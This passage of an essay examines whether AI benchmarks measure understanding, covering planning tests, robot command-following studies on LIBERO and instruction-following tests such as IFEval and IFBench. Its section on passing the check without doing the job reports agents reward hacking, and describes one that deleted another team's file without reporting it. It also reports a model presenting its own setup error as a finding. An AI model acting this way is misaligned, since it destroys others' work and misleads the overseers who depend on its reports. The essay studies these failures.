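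Random names no longer disguise the blocks world. In its working, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised the problem from the structure of the rules alone. A good human puzzle-solver would do the same, but the model may therefore be using what it has read about blocks even when the word "block" never appears. Better evidence that it can plan from unfamiliar rules comes from four other kinds of problem in the study, such as delivering passengers by lift, which it never recognised. It solved 134 of those 180 problems with random names, only seven fewer than with the original names.

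*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) tested newer models between June and September 2026, and the results look much worse. It used PlanBench's prompts and split the blocks problems into an easy set with three blocks and a harder set with more. On the harder set, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem when prompted in a formal planning language, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90 percent. When prompted in ordinary English, all three solved none, with or without a worked example.

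GPT-6 Sol is unlikely to be worse at this than GPT-4, which solved about a third of PlanBench's standard problems in English. The same three models also scored between 90 and 100 percent with another English prompt that asked them to track the state of the blocks after every action.

The detailed results suggest that the test was at fault. With one of the English prompts, the three models had identical averages on every published measure, to two decimal places. For example, their plans all needed an average of 12.85 corrections. Models from three companies are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way by chance. It is more likely that they all gave nearly the same answers, and that the checking program compared those answers with the wrong problems or misread them.

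On the three-block set, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 34 to 38 percent of the problems with the ordinary English prompts, yet every action it listed was correct. Its plans were incomplete, perhaps because they were cut off. Across all models and kinds of problem, Armony and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the 16,000 plans they expected, because the model returned nothing, ran out of time or wrote something their program could not read. They attribute the low scores to the models having no way to track the state of the blocks, but on the blocks problems, a mistake in the test seems more likely.

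### A plan is not a command

Planning and understanding a command are separate abilities. Fast Downward solved all 600 PlanBench problems but can't read English. People can understand a problem and still get it wrong. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a preliminary trial in which people scored 70 percent when asked for the optimal plan in the blocks world. The other 30 percent of answers were presumably planning mistakes, since the instructions were simple.

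A PlanBench prompt also leaves out most of what makes a command hard to understand. It lists every relevant fact, defines every action and states the goal exactly. It never contains an ambiguous order such as "grasp the pyramid", so a perfect score would not show whether a model would ask which pyramid the user meant.

o1-preview's answer to one of the impossible problems included the claim that block a was on block c, because a was on b and b was on c. Valmeekam and colleagues rightly marked this wrong, since their prompt had defined "on" as directly on top. In conversation, people also use "on" to mean anywhere above in a stack, which is why SHRDLU prompted its user to choose between the two senses.

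Planning still matters to someone who gives a robot a long command. The recent scores show that a model can keep track of what each action changes over hundreds of steps. GPT-4 looked so weak beside SHRDLU because it failed to do this over a single conversation. The recent scores provide little evidence, however, about whether the model has understood what the person wants.

Claude's conversation about trading a squirt gun tested understanding and involved almost no planning. The Universe of Discourse concluded that a language model has a model of trading and property, "or at least of how we talk about such things".

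Hesse's experiment comes closest to testing both abilities, since SHRDLU's dialogue contains vague orders, pronouns and questions about reasons, as well as blocks to move. GPT-5 Pro's 38 points are therefore more relevant to understanding commands than any planning score, though they come from one run on a famous set of questions. Hesse's web page also lets visitors type their own orders to the GPT models. Someone could collect a few hundred of those orders and calculate the models' failure rate, which nobody ever had for SHRDLU.

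## Do robots that pass command benchmarks use the command?

The closest present-day counterpart of SHRDLU is a robot arm that runs on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written command and outputs movements. Someone types "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and the arm puts the can in the basket. The model has to find the can in the images, because nobody types in a list of objects first. In the 1970s, Minsky and Papert wanted this sort of machine, with a camera and a hand, for replacing diodes.

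Several of these models complete more than 95 percent of the tasks in the field's most popular benchmark. A model could get most of that score without receiving a command, so the score alone doesn't show that these models understand the commands.

### Learning by imitation

Builders usually start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. People often make these recordings by operating a robot arm remotely. Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the arm's joints, the arm's movements and a short description of the task, such as "clean up the kitchen". During training, the model receives everything except the movements, and the training process adjusts it until the movements it outputs are close to the recorded ones.

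*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion adjustable numbers and takes images from up to four cameras. It outputs 50 small movements at a time, or one second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then the model produces a new set from fresh images.

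Training by imitation rewards the right movements, whatever information the model used to produce them. If the scene alone predicts the arm's movements, nothing in the training pushes the model to use the command. The most popular benchmark contains many scenes like that.

### The LIBERO tasks

LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, call the "common currency" of the field. Researchers usually report scores on 40 of its tasks, in four sets of ten. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) went through the files that define them and worked out what the command contributes in each set:

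- **Goal.** All ten tasks take place in one scene, with the same objects. The robot may have to put the bowl on the plate, open the middle drawer or push the plate to the front of the stove, and only the command determines which.
- **Object.** Each task has its own scene. The robot always puts one item in a basket, and the command names the item.
- **Spatial.** The robot always puts a black bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the command picks one out by its position, for example next to the cookie box.
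- **Long.** These tasks have more steps, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it. Eight of the nine scenes have only one task.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tasks are almost the same as the training tasks. The command, the objects and the goal are identical, and the starting positions differ by amounts too small to notice.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured how well a model could do on LIBERO without commands. They trained one model in the usual way and another on the same recordings with the commands removed. The second model's success rate is a *no-command baseline*.

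| Set | Trained with commands (%) | Trained without commands (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| Average | 96.5 | 71.4 |

On Goal, the model without commands did about as well as if it had picked one of the ten tasks at random. On Object, it did slightly better than the model with commands. It scored 90 percent on Spatial even though the two bowls are identical. Each task in that set has its own arrangement of objects, so the model could learn which bowl goes with which arrangement.

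Lian and colleagues explain the result with an inequality from information theory:

*I*(command; action | scene) ≤ *H*(command | scene)

The right-hand side is how uncertain we are about the command once we have seen the scene. The left-hand side is how much the command and the action can reveal about each other, given the scene. In the Goal scene, ten commands are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An Object scene has only one possible command, so the uncertainty is zero, and the left-hand side must be zero too. No model could learn to connect the words with the movements from Object recordings alone, however many it had.

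Other benchmarks have the same flaw as LIBERO. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, Lian and colleagues' model scored 44.6 percent without commands, while a model that had them scored 47.8 percent. In earlier tests where programs followed directions through a building or around a grid, a program could often do well while using little of the wording.

### Blank commands and wrong ones

The no-command baseline shows that a model can pass most of LIBERO without commands, but a model trained with commands might still use them. To find out, researchers have to change the commands they give such a model.

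Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, replaced the command with a blank. OpenVLA-OFT, a popular model, succeeded about as often as before on the Object tasks. The paper reports a large drop only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the Goal result in *LangForce*. The two papers tested different models, but any model given a blank command in the Goal scene has ten possible tasks and no way to tell which one is wanted, so the *LangForce* result is easier to believe.

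Success with a blank command doesn't prove that a model ignores commands. The model may do a familiar task by default and still do a different one when asked. A more revealing test is to change the command, as Fei and colleagues did on the Object tasks by naming another item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The old and new commands form a *contrast pair*, two slightly different commands that call for different actions in the same scene.

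Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the trials that Fei and colleagues examined, the arm carried out the original task. Told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup, which was the right item for that scene in training. In another scene, it was told to pick up the tomato sauce and took the butter. The low success rate alone would not have shown this, because the models were also bad at picking up objects from unfamiliar positions, so the arm could have reached for the right item and missed.

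*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found the same fault using different commands that went against the usual task for the scene. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0.4 percent of trials.

Other models are harder to classify. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also swapped commands while keeping the scene fixed, and recorded what the arm did, not just whether it succeeded. On the Object tasks, one of the two models tested did what the command said in 28 percent of trials, the scene's usual task in 30 percent, and neither in 42 percent. Since a model that ignored the words would have kept doing the usual task, this one evidently used both the words and the scene, and it often failed when they disagreed.

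Zhou and colleagues tried meaningless commands. When they replaced an order to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements and still reached for the salad dressing. They then restored the command and changed the scene. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they left the spot empty, it closed its gripper on the air where the bottle had been.

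SHRDLU would have done better on all three. It would have stopped at "xxx" because the word was not in its dictionary, and its search for a bottle would have failed if no bottle was on its list. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because their training recordings always show an arm doing a task and include no examples of an arm staying still because the order made no sense or the object was missing. Still, anyone who saw only the successful trials would assume the model had looked for the salad dressing and found it.

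### Why rewording is a weak test

Fei and colleagues also ran a larger set of *perturbation tests*, which change one feature of a task and measure how far success falls. They tested ten models on LIBERO tasks, changing the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the command, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the arrangement of objects. Some models that normally scored about 95 percent fell below 30 when the camera moved or the arm started from a different position. The table gives the success rates of four models, in percent, for some of the changes.

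| Model | Nothing changed | Camera | Arm's starting position | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

Rewording the commands hurt performance less than most of the other changes did, even though some of the new wording was very strange. In one rewrite, a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food" and the stove became "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". A model that copes with this may understand English very well, or it may be ignoring the words altogether. A test that only rewords commands can't distinguish these possibilities, because rewording doesn't affect a model that ignores the words.

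Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore the instructions completely. This is too strong, at least for the models in the table, whose success rates fell by 16 to 50 percentage points when only the wording changed. If a model never used the command, changing the wording would not have affected its success rate.

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more informative by paraphrasing the command, removing it, or replacing it with either a command for another task or random English words. They trained two models on 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms and ran 200 trials of each task under each condition.

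The simpler model, ACT, was trained only on the benchmark's own recordings. None of the four changes affected it much, so it had almost certainly learned to recognise the task from the scene. Yet without the changes, ACT scored higher than the other model, with an average success rate of 44.5 percent on the two-armed tasks. Choosing between the two by score would therefore have favoured the model that ignored commands.

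The other model was π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. On the two-armed tasks, it lost 64 percent of its usual success when the command was paraphrased, 72 percent when there was no command, 88 percent with a command for another task, and 91 percent with random words. A robot that tries to obey should fail the original task when given a command for another one, but a paraphrase should make little difference because it means the same thing. π0.5 was using the words but depended on the particular wording. It had only 12.6 percent success before any change, so a more competent model might show a different pattern.

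The two faults can occur in the same model. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, in 93,800 trials. The models' success rates were between 79 and 97 percent on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and averaged between about 40 and 63 percent under disturbance. Only four of the disturbances affected the command, one of them by adding an irrelevant clause to the original instruction. This addition reduced OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to less than 2 percent of their normal success rates, while the other five models kept at least 60 percent of theirs.

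OpenVLA-OFT, the model that picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter, moved in almost the same way whichever item the command named. Yet it failed when the command included an extra clause. So the command does affect its movements, but not in the way a person would expect from something that understands commands.

Another of the four disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* removed details from the command, such as which of two objects the speaker meant, but still required the robot to do the original task. A robot can pass reliably only by getting the missing detail elsewhere, such as from the usual arrangement of the scene. SHRDLU, which asked its user which pyramid he meant, would have failed. A high score under this disturbance may therefore indicate that the model relies on the shortcut.

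### Training that makes the words necessary

More varied training recordings generally help a model, but they don't necessarily make it rely on the command. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 further recordings with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds and wordings, and its overall score on their disturbed tasks rose from about 68 to 80 percent. But they made these recordings by replaying the original tasks in altered scenes, so if a scene still has only one task, the model doesn't need the command to know what to do.

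*RobustVLA*, a training method from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), has a similar limitation. It teaches a model to produce the same movements when someone rewords the command or disturbs the image, and it raised the average success of π0 by 12.6 percentage points across 17 disturbances. This helps make a robot dependable, but a model that ignores the command already produces the same movements for every wording, so training on reworded commands does nothing to correct it.

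Lian and colleagues' own method is designed to discourage the shortcut during training. Their model predicts the movements twice, once from the scene alone and once from the scene and the command. An extra training term rewards movements that make the command easier to infer than it is from the scene alone. On four tasks in simulated scenes unlike the training recordings, the success rate rose from 55.2 to 66.5 percent. The method in *When Vision Overrides Language* also compares predictions with and without the command, but it does so while the robot is working, and it exaggerates the difference between them. This helped π0.5 follow commands that went against the scene, but the model still succeeded only 10.3 percent of the time on the tasks furthest from its training.

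The best evidence from real robots comes from *PerturBot* (2026), in which Liu, Sima and colleagues changed the training data for π0.5 in three ways. They inserted distracting objects into the images from the camera on the robot's wrist, without changing the correct movement. They expanded the commands with details such as the object's colour, its position and how to grasp it. They also added pieces of failed attempts and random movements, each relabelled with what the arm actually did. For instance, part of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl might become an example of moving an empty gripper to the left.

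The robot then attempted 50 pick-and-place tasks. Each had six objects and three containers, chosen from 100 items and laid out in an arrangement the robot had not seen in training. The command named one object and one container. The robot succeeded in 21 tasks (42 percent) after ordinary training and in 42 tasks (84 percent) after PerturBot's training. Doubling the number of recordings in ordinary training raised its success rate only to 48 percent.

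Even the 42 percent success rate shows that π0.5 used the command. A robot that picked an object and a container at random would choose the right combination once in 18 tries on average, so its expected success rate would be at most about 6 percent. The arrangements in PerturBot's training material rarely repeated, so π0.5 could not infer the task from the scene alone, as a model can in most of LIBERO. The same kind of model that fails contrast pairs in LIBERO does learn to connect words with objects when it has suitable training material.

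Much of PerturBot's improvement came from correcting other faults. When someone placed a distracting object near the wrist camera, the ordinary model reached for it in 68 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent after the new training. When the gripper closed on nothing, the ordinary model lifted it as if it held the object 82 percent of the time, and the new training cut this to 24 percent. With the more detailed commands alone, success rose from 42 to 54 percent, a difference that chance could produce in 50 trials.

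Liu and colleagues therefore measured separately whether the model's planned movements depended on the right things. They edited each input in two ways. A paraphrase should leave the movement unchanged, while naming another object should change it by a known amount. If *R* is how much the model changes its movement when it shouldn't, and *S* is the share of the required change it makes when it should, the score is

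2*S*(1 − *R*) / (*S* + 1 − *R*)

A model that ignores the command never changes its movement, so *R* is 0, but *S* is also 0, which makes the score 0. A perfect model scores 1. For edits to the command, π0.5 scored 0.24 after ordinary training and 0.57 after PerturBot's training. This is a large improvement, but the model was still far from changing its movements only when the meaning of the command changed.

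### Commands in unfamiliar kitchens

Most of these experiments used models that were at least a year old by late 2026 and had often been trained further on a narrow set of tasks. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on a much wider range of material, including data from several types of robot and from real homes, failed attempts, and videos of people. The variety of the robot recordings mattered as well as their number. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of the recordings with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

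Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six commands in a row, such as orders to tidy objects or wipe up a spill. The rooms were messy and allowed many actions, so the robot could not infer the command from the scene. The researchers report that π0.7 had a high success rate, well above those of π0.5 and π0.6. It also did better than the older models on commands that described objects in unusual ways, such as an order to pick up the object the speaker would use to eat soup.

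This is good evidence that the model uses commands in places it has never been. But the company chose the rooms and the commands, so the results are closer to a demonstration than a test, even though it counted the failures. Ai and colleagues report success rates above 90 percent on many familiar tasks and between 60 and 80 percent on unfamiliar ones, but they admit that with so much training material, they can't be sure which tasks are new to the model.

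An outside test of π0.5 is a reason for caution. *RoboFollow* (2026) scored whether robots went for the right thing separately from whether they completed the task. In two simulated scenes, π0.5 scored at least 99 percent on familiar commands, but its score dropped sharply after small changes, so clumsiness could not fully explain the drop. In a small trial on a real robot, it completed 20 of 40 familiar commands and 6 of 40 new ones. The new commands involved a different mix of picking up and stacking, so they may simply have been harder.

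The most convincing trials of π0.7 used commands that contradicted the pattern in its training data. In the training recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. A model that relied on the scene rather than the command would have cleared the table in the usual way. The older models did poorly on the reversed task, but π0.7 could do it.

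The researchers also had recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of robots moving it back. When they told π0.7 to return the food to the fridge, its success depended on a second model, which turned each instruction into a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. π0.7 then moved the arm to match the picture. Using the second model is fair because it is part of the system and can go wherever the robot goes, but on this task it did much of the interpreting of the words.

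## Do tests of written instructions measure understanding?

Some robots succeed without using the command because the scene is enough to determine the right action. A language model that receives only text has no scene, so nothing indicates that it should write a recipe unless someone asks for one. Tests of written instructions have a different weakness, because a model can do exactly what the words require and still miss what the person wanted.

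### Instructions that a program can check

Most of these tests derive from IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They wanted to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and language-model graders, which may be biased or make mistakes, so they used only demands that a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words" or "mention the keyword of AI at least 3 times". IFEval has about 500 prompts and 25 types of demand.

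By 2025, many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, and so did some small ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* to test whether the skill carried over to new demands. They added 58 new types of demand, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to 300 unpublished requests from real chatbot users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. The researchers concluded that most models had *overfitted* to IFEval, meaning they had learned its 25 types of demand instead of the general skill.

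The fall in scores doesn't prove this, because the researchers chose difficult demands. Balancing statements against questions is harder than writing 400 words, even for someone who has never seen either test. A smaller experiment on limits such as "at most N sentences" gave better evidence, because a person who understands "at most 30 sentences" needs no extra practice to understand "at most 10". When tested on limits between 1 and 20, a model trained on limits between 20 and 40 did worse than one trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range did about as well as the one trained on the tested range, or better.

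### A tiramisu recipe with no repeated words

One example from Pyatkin and colleagues is a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. A program can check this by comparing the number of words in the reply with the number of different words. The table shows the result this check would give for four replies.

| Reply | Passes the check? | Usable recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| "Whisk eggs with sugar. Fold in mascarpone. Dip biscuits into coffee, layer everything, chill overnight." | Yes | Barely |
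| "Whisk coffee overnight, chill eggs into biscuits, layer mascarpone with everything." | Yes | No |
| "Tiramisu." | Yes | No |
| A full recipe with quantities that uses "the" nine times | No | Yes |

The program does not check whether the reply is a recipe, whether the steps are in the right order or whether the result would be edible. It also can't check whether the model understood the purpose of the demand, because the demand has no apparent purpose that could guide the model's choices. By contrast, someone who asks for a recipe in under 100 words may want to fit it on a card, and a thoughtful cook would then leave out the history of the dessert rather than the quantities.

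Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them whenever the checking programs accepted a reply. They then ran other tests, including AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model picks the better of two replies, one from the model being tested and one from a reference model. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
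| Tülu 3 8B, before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after this training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after this training | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

Tülu became much better at meeting the demands, but the judge preferred its replies less often. Many models had put the recipe ahead of the rule about repeated words, but after this training they tended to put the rule first.

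Qwen is the extreme case. It scored low on the other tests because it had not received the usual training for conversation, yet it beat Claude 4 Sonnet on IFBench, where Sonnet scored below 50. Someone who chose a model by its IFBench score would have picked Qwen, even though the judge preferred its replies in only about one in ninety comparisons.

Newer tests check more. *LIFT* (2026) describes one that includes demands about content and demands that apply to only part of the reply. Another 2026 test, MOSAIC, puts up to 20 demands in a prompt, but they concern only format, style and structure. InFoBench, from 2024, splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, some of them about content.

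Grading the content of a response usually requires a judge that can read, often another model. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for instance, used GPT-4o mini to grade demands that no program could check. A model can judge whether a recipe is any good, but using one brings back the unreliable grading that IFEval was designed to avoid. Most program-checked tests also still centre on English, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) points out.

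*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against a model's training habits, such as a request for code without the usual explanatory comments. A model that follows its habits will fail, as it would if told to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub.

### The same request in other words

IFEval gives each demand in one wording, but users phrase the same request in many ways. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a test of 46 models on variants of IFEval's prompts that slightly changed the phrasing, context or task. A model got credit for an item only if it passed every variant, and some models' scores fell by as much as 61.8 percent.

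Chance alone explains part of such a fall. If a model passes 95 percent of prompts and its failures are scattered at random, it will pass all ten versions of a prompt only 60 percent of the time, even if the wording makes no difference. A fair comparison would repeat the original prompt ten times and require the model to pass every time. Still, the stricter score is closer to what users care about, since someone who relies on a model every day needs it to work each time.

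Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem can lower a model's accuracy more than rewording it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added such remarks to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent. The models tested date from 2024, and the kiwi problem is now so well known that a correct answer would show little.

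The models subtracted the kiwis, which suggests they had learned that a number in a school problem is nearly always there to be used. A child might make the same mistake for the same reason. It is a failure to understand the question, but a less strange one than a robot arm's failure when someone adds a clause to its command.

### Defining a word and using it

GPT-4o's failure to write in a rhyme scheme it had just explained is one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), a study of when a few correct answers justify concluding that someone understands a concept. Its answer is a more exact version of Dennett's quick-probe assumption.

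They treat a person's grasp of a concept as a function *f* that sorts examples into valid and invalid, and call the correct one *f*\*. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables has the wrong function, and every haiku he writes will be wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand things in only a few typical ways, a small set of questions *S* can rule all of them out:

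if *f* is a way that people interpret the concept, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

The researchers call *S* a *keystone*. An exam works for people because its questions form something like a keystone. The same questions might not work for a language model, which may misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does. The researchers say a model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong. The term refers to the sham villages that Winograd also had in mind when he talked about AI demonstrations.

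To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to recognise examples, produce one, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. The models failed about 40 percent of the time at producing examples and about as often at editing them. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 55 percent, but on a scale where guessing counts as 100. The models got just over a quarter of these questions wrong.

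One objection is that people also define concepts they can't use. A student may recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel, which is roughly what the models had to do. By the study's definition, a person who passes a keystone can use the concept. Whether defining a concept is a keystone for people is an empirical question, which could be tested by giving the same tasks to people who have defined the concept correctly.

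Some of the failures may also come from poor execution. A language model receives text in chunks that don't match syllables, so it may understand what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables. But that can't explain mistakes about game theory. The models tested are also old, though DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among them, did no better overall than the others.

I find the objection about people persuasive for the 40 percent, but less so for the third step of the rhyme example, where GPT-4o correctly classified its own line as not rhyming. The model could evidently distinguish rhymes from non-rhymes but had not used that ability when writing the line.

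### Does the test measure what its name says?

In psychology, a test's *construct validity* is how well it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A test of "instruction following" has high construct validity if models that do well on it are good at following instructions in general. If its validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

*Measuring what Matters* (November 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most of the articles could not tell whether differences between models were due to chance. The reviewers warned that a weak link between a test's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can mislead research and policy, and they published a checklist for test designers.

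*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should largely agree, and tests of different abilities should not agree too closely. The IFBench results are a small example of tests failing the first check. After training, Tülu scored more than four points higher than Qwen on IFEval but nine points lower on IFBench, although both tests are meant to measure how precisely a model follows instructions.

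Benchmarks can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the research group Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed. The group could not judge the other four because too little information was available.

### Two models with the same score

Epoch AI also combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of ability, which necessarily hides differences between skills. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software alone.

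Epoch then tried the models on its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result by the share of requirements it met, using requirements they would apply to an employee. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 percent. Newer versions of the two models, released in November, again roughly tied on the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own tasks. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

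The October set had only 11 tasks, so a 17-point gap might shrink or grow with a different set. The tasks are also harder than a random sample of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

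Both models followed the request literally: one ran an experiment and the other drew a chart. But people run experiments to learn something true and draw charts so that others can see a pattern. One could call these failures of judgement and say that the models fully understood the order. Winograd and Flores would probably have compared them to the answer about water in the eggplant. Either way, a program that counted words or looked for a chart in the right format would have passed both results.

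Paying clients set a similar standard in the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents attempt real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 percent to 16.1 percent in the eight months to July 2026. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that each project is well defined and fairly self-contained. Even these projects therefore leave out part of a normal job, since somebody has already worked out what the client wants and written it down.

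### Passing the check without doing the job

Unlike a chatbot, an agent with access to tools can interfere with the check. Evaluators call this *reward hacking*. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

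Cheating rates varied widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, but Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The order of the models that cheated least is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

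A high rate of cheating is not evidence that a model misunderstands its instructions. An agent that tampers with a scoring program has usually worked out what the program checks, and it may know that the user wanted something else. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this sort of behaviour in about 20,000 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. One could argue that they were following the instruction literally.

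That defence doesn't cover Vaid's other results. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Seeing a teammate cheat can hardly have made them understand the task so much less. They could do the task honestly, but whether they did depended on what their teammates did.

Cheating affects what a test score means. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, has found that agents can use their tools to cheat on its tests, and built a program to search old transcripts for cases. If nobody reads the transcripts, cheating that works is scored as success. But a model that cheats less is not necessarily more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests but finished well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work.

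### Asking which pyramid

SHRDLU's failures were often easy to see. It stopped at any word missing from its dictionary, and it would not pick up "the pyramid" when there were three, so a user who typed an unclear order usually found out at once. It could also fail silently, as when it apparently left a green cube out of a list.

Unknown words rarely stop language models, which can reply fluently to nearly any request. A user who reads GPT-6 Astra's account of its pilot experiment gets no warning that the main finding is a mistake in the setup, and would have to check the work to discover it.

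*QuestBench* (2025), by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, tests whether models can identify what is missing from a request. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. In the planning problems, which are set in the blocks world, the missing fact concerns the starting arrangement. The leading models of early 2025 did very well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40 to 50 percent of the time in logic and planning. They often failed on problems they could solve when given all the facts, so being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee that a model can identify which fact is missing.

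In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested agents on a task closer to ordinary work. They removed details from descriptions of software faults and let the agents ask a simulated user questions. Agents that asked got useful information and repaired more of the faults. But on their own, the agents seldom asked, and they were poor at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones.

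Training may be partly responsible for models' failure to ask about ambiguous instructions. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi pointed out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) that the people who rate replies for training usually see one reply at a time. A confident guess then looks more helpful than a question, even if the guess turns out to be wrong two messages later. If this is right, models don't ask largely because their makers rewarded them for guessing, and different training should help.

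SHRDLU output a clarifying question when it could not continue, but it could detect only the ambiguities that Winograd had provided for. A language model can recognise a far wider range of ambiguities, and will usually explain one if somebody points it out, but it can always continue without clarification. The harm from a wrong guess depends on the command. A user who gets the wrong poem can correct the mistake in a few seconds, but the team that lost its file may have needed days to recover.

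### What breadth adds

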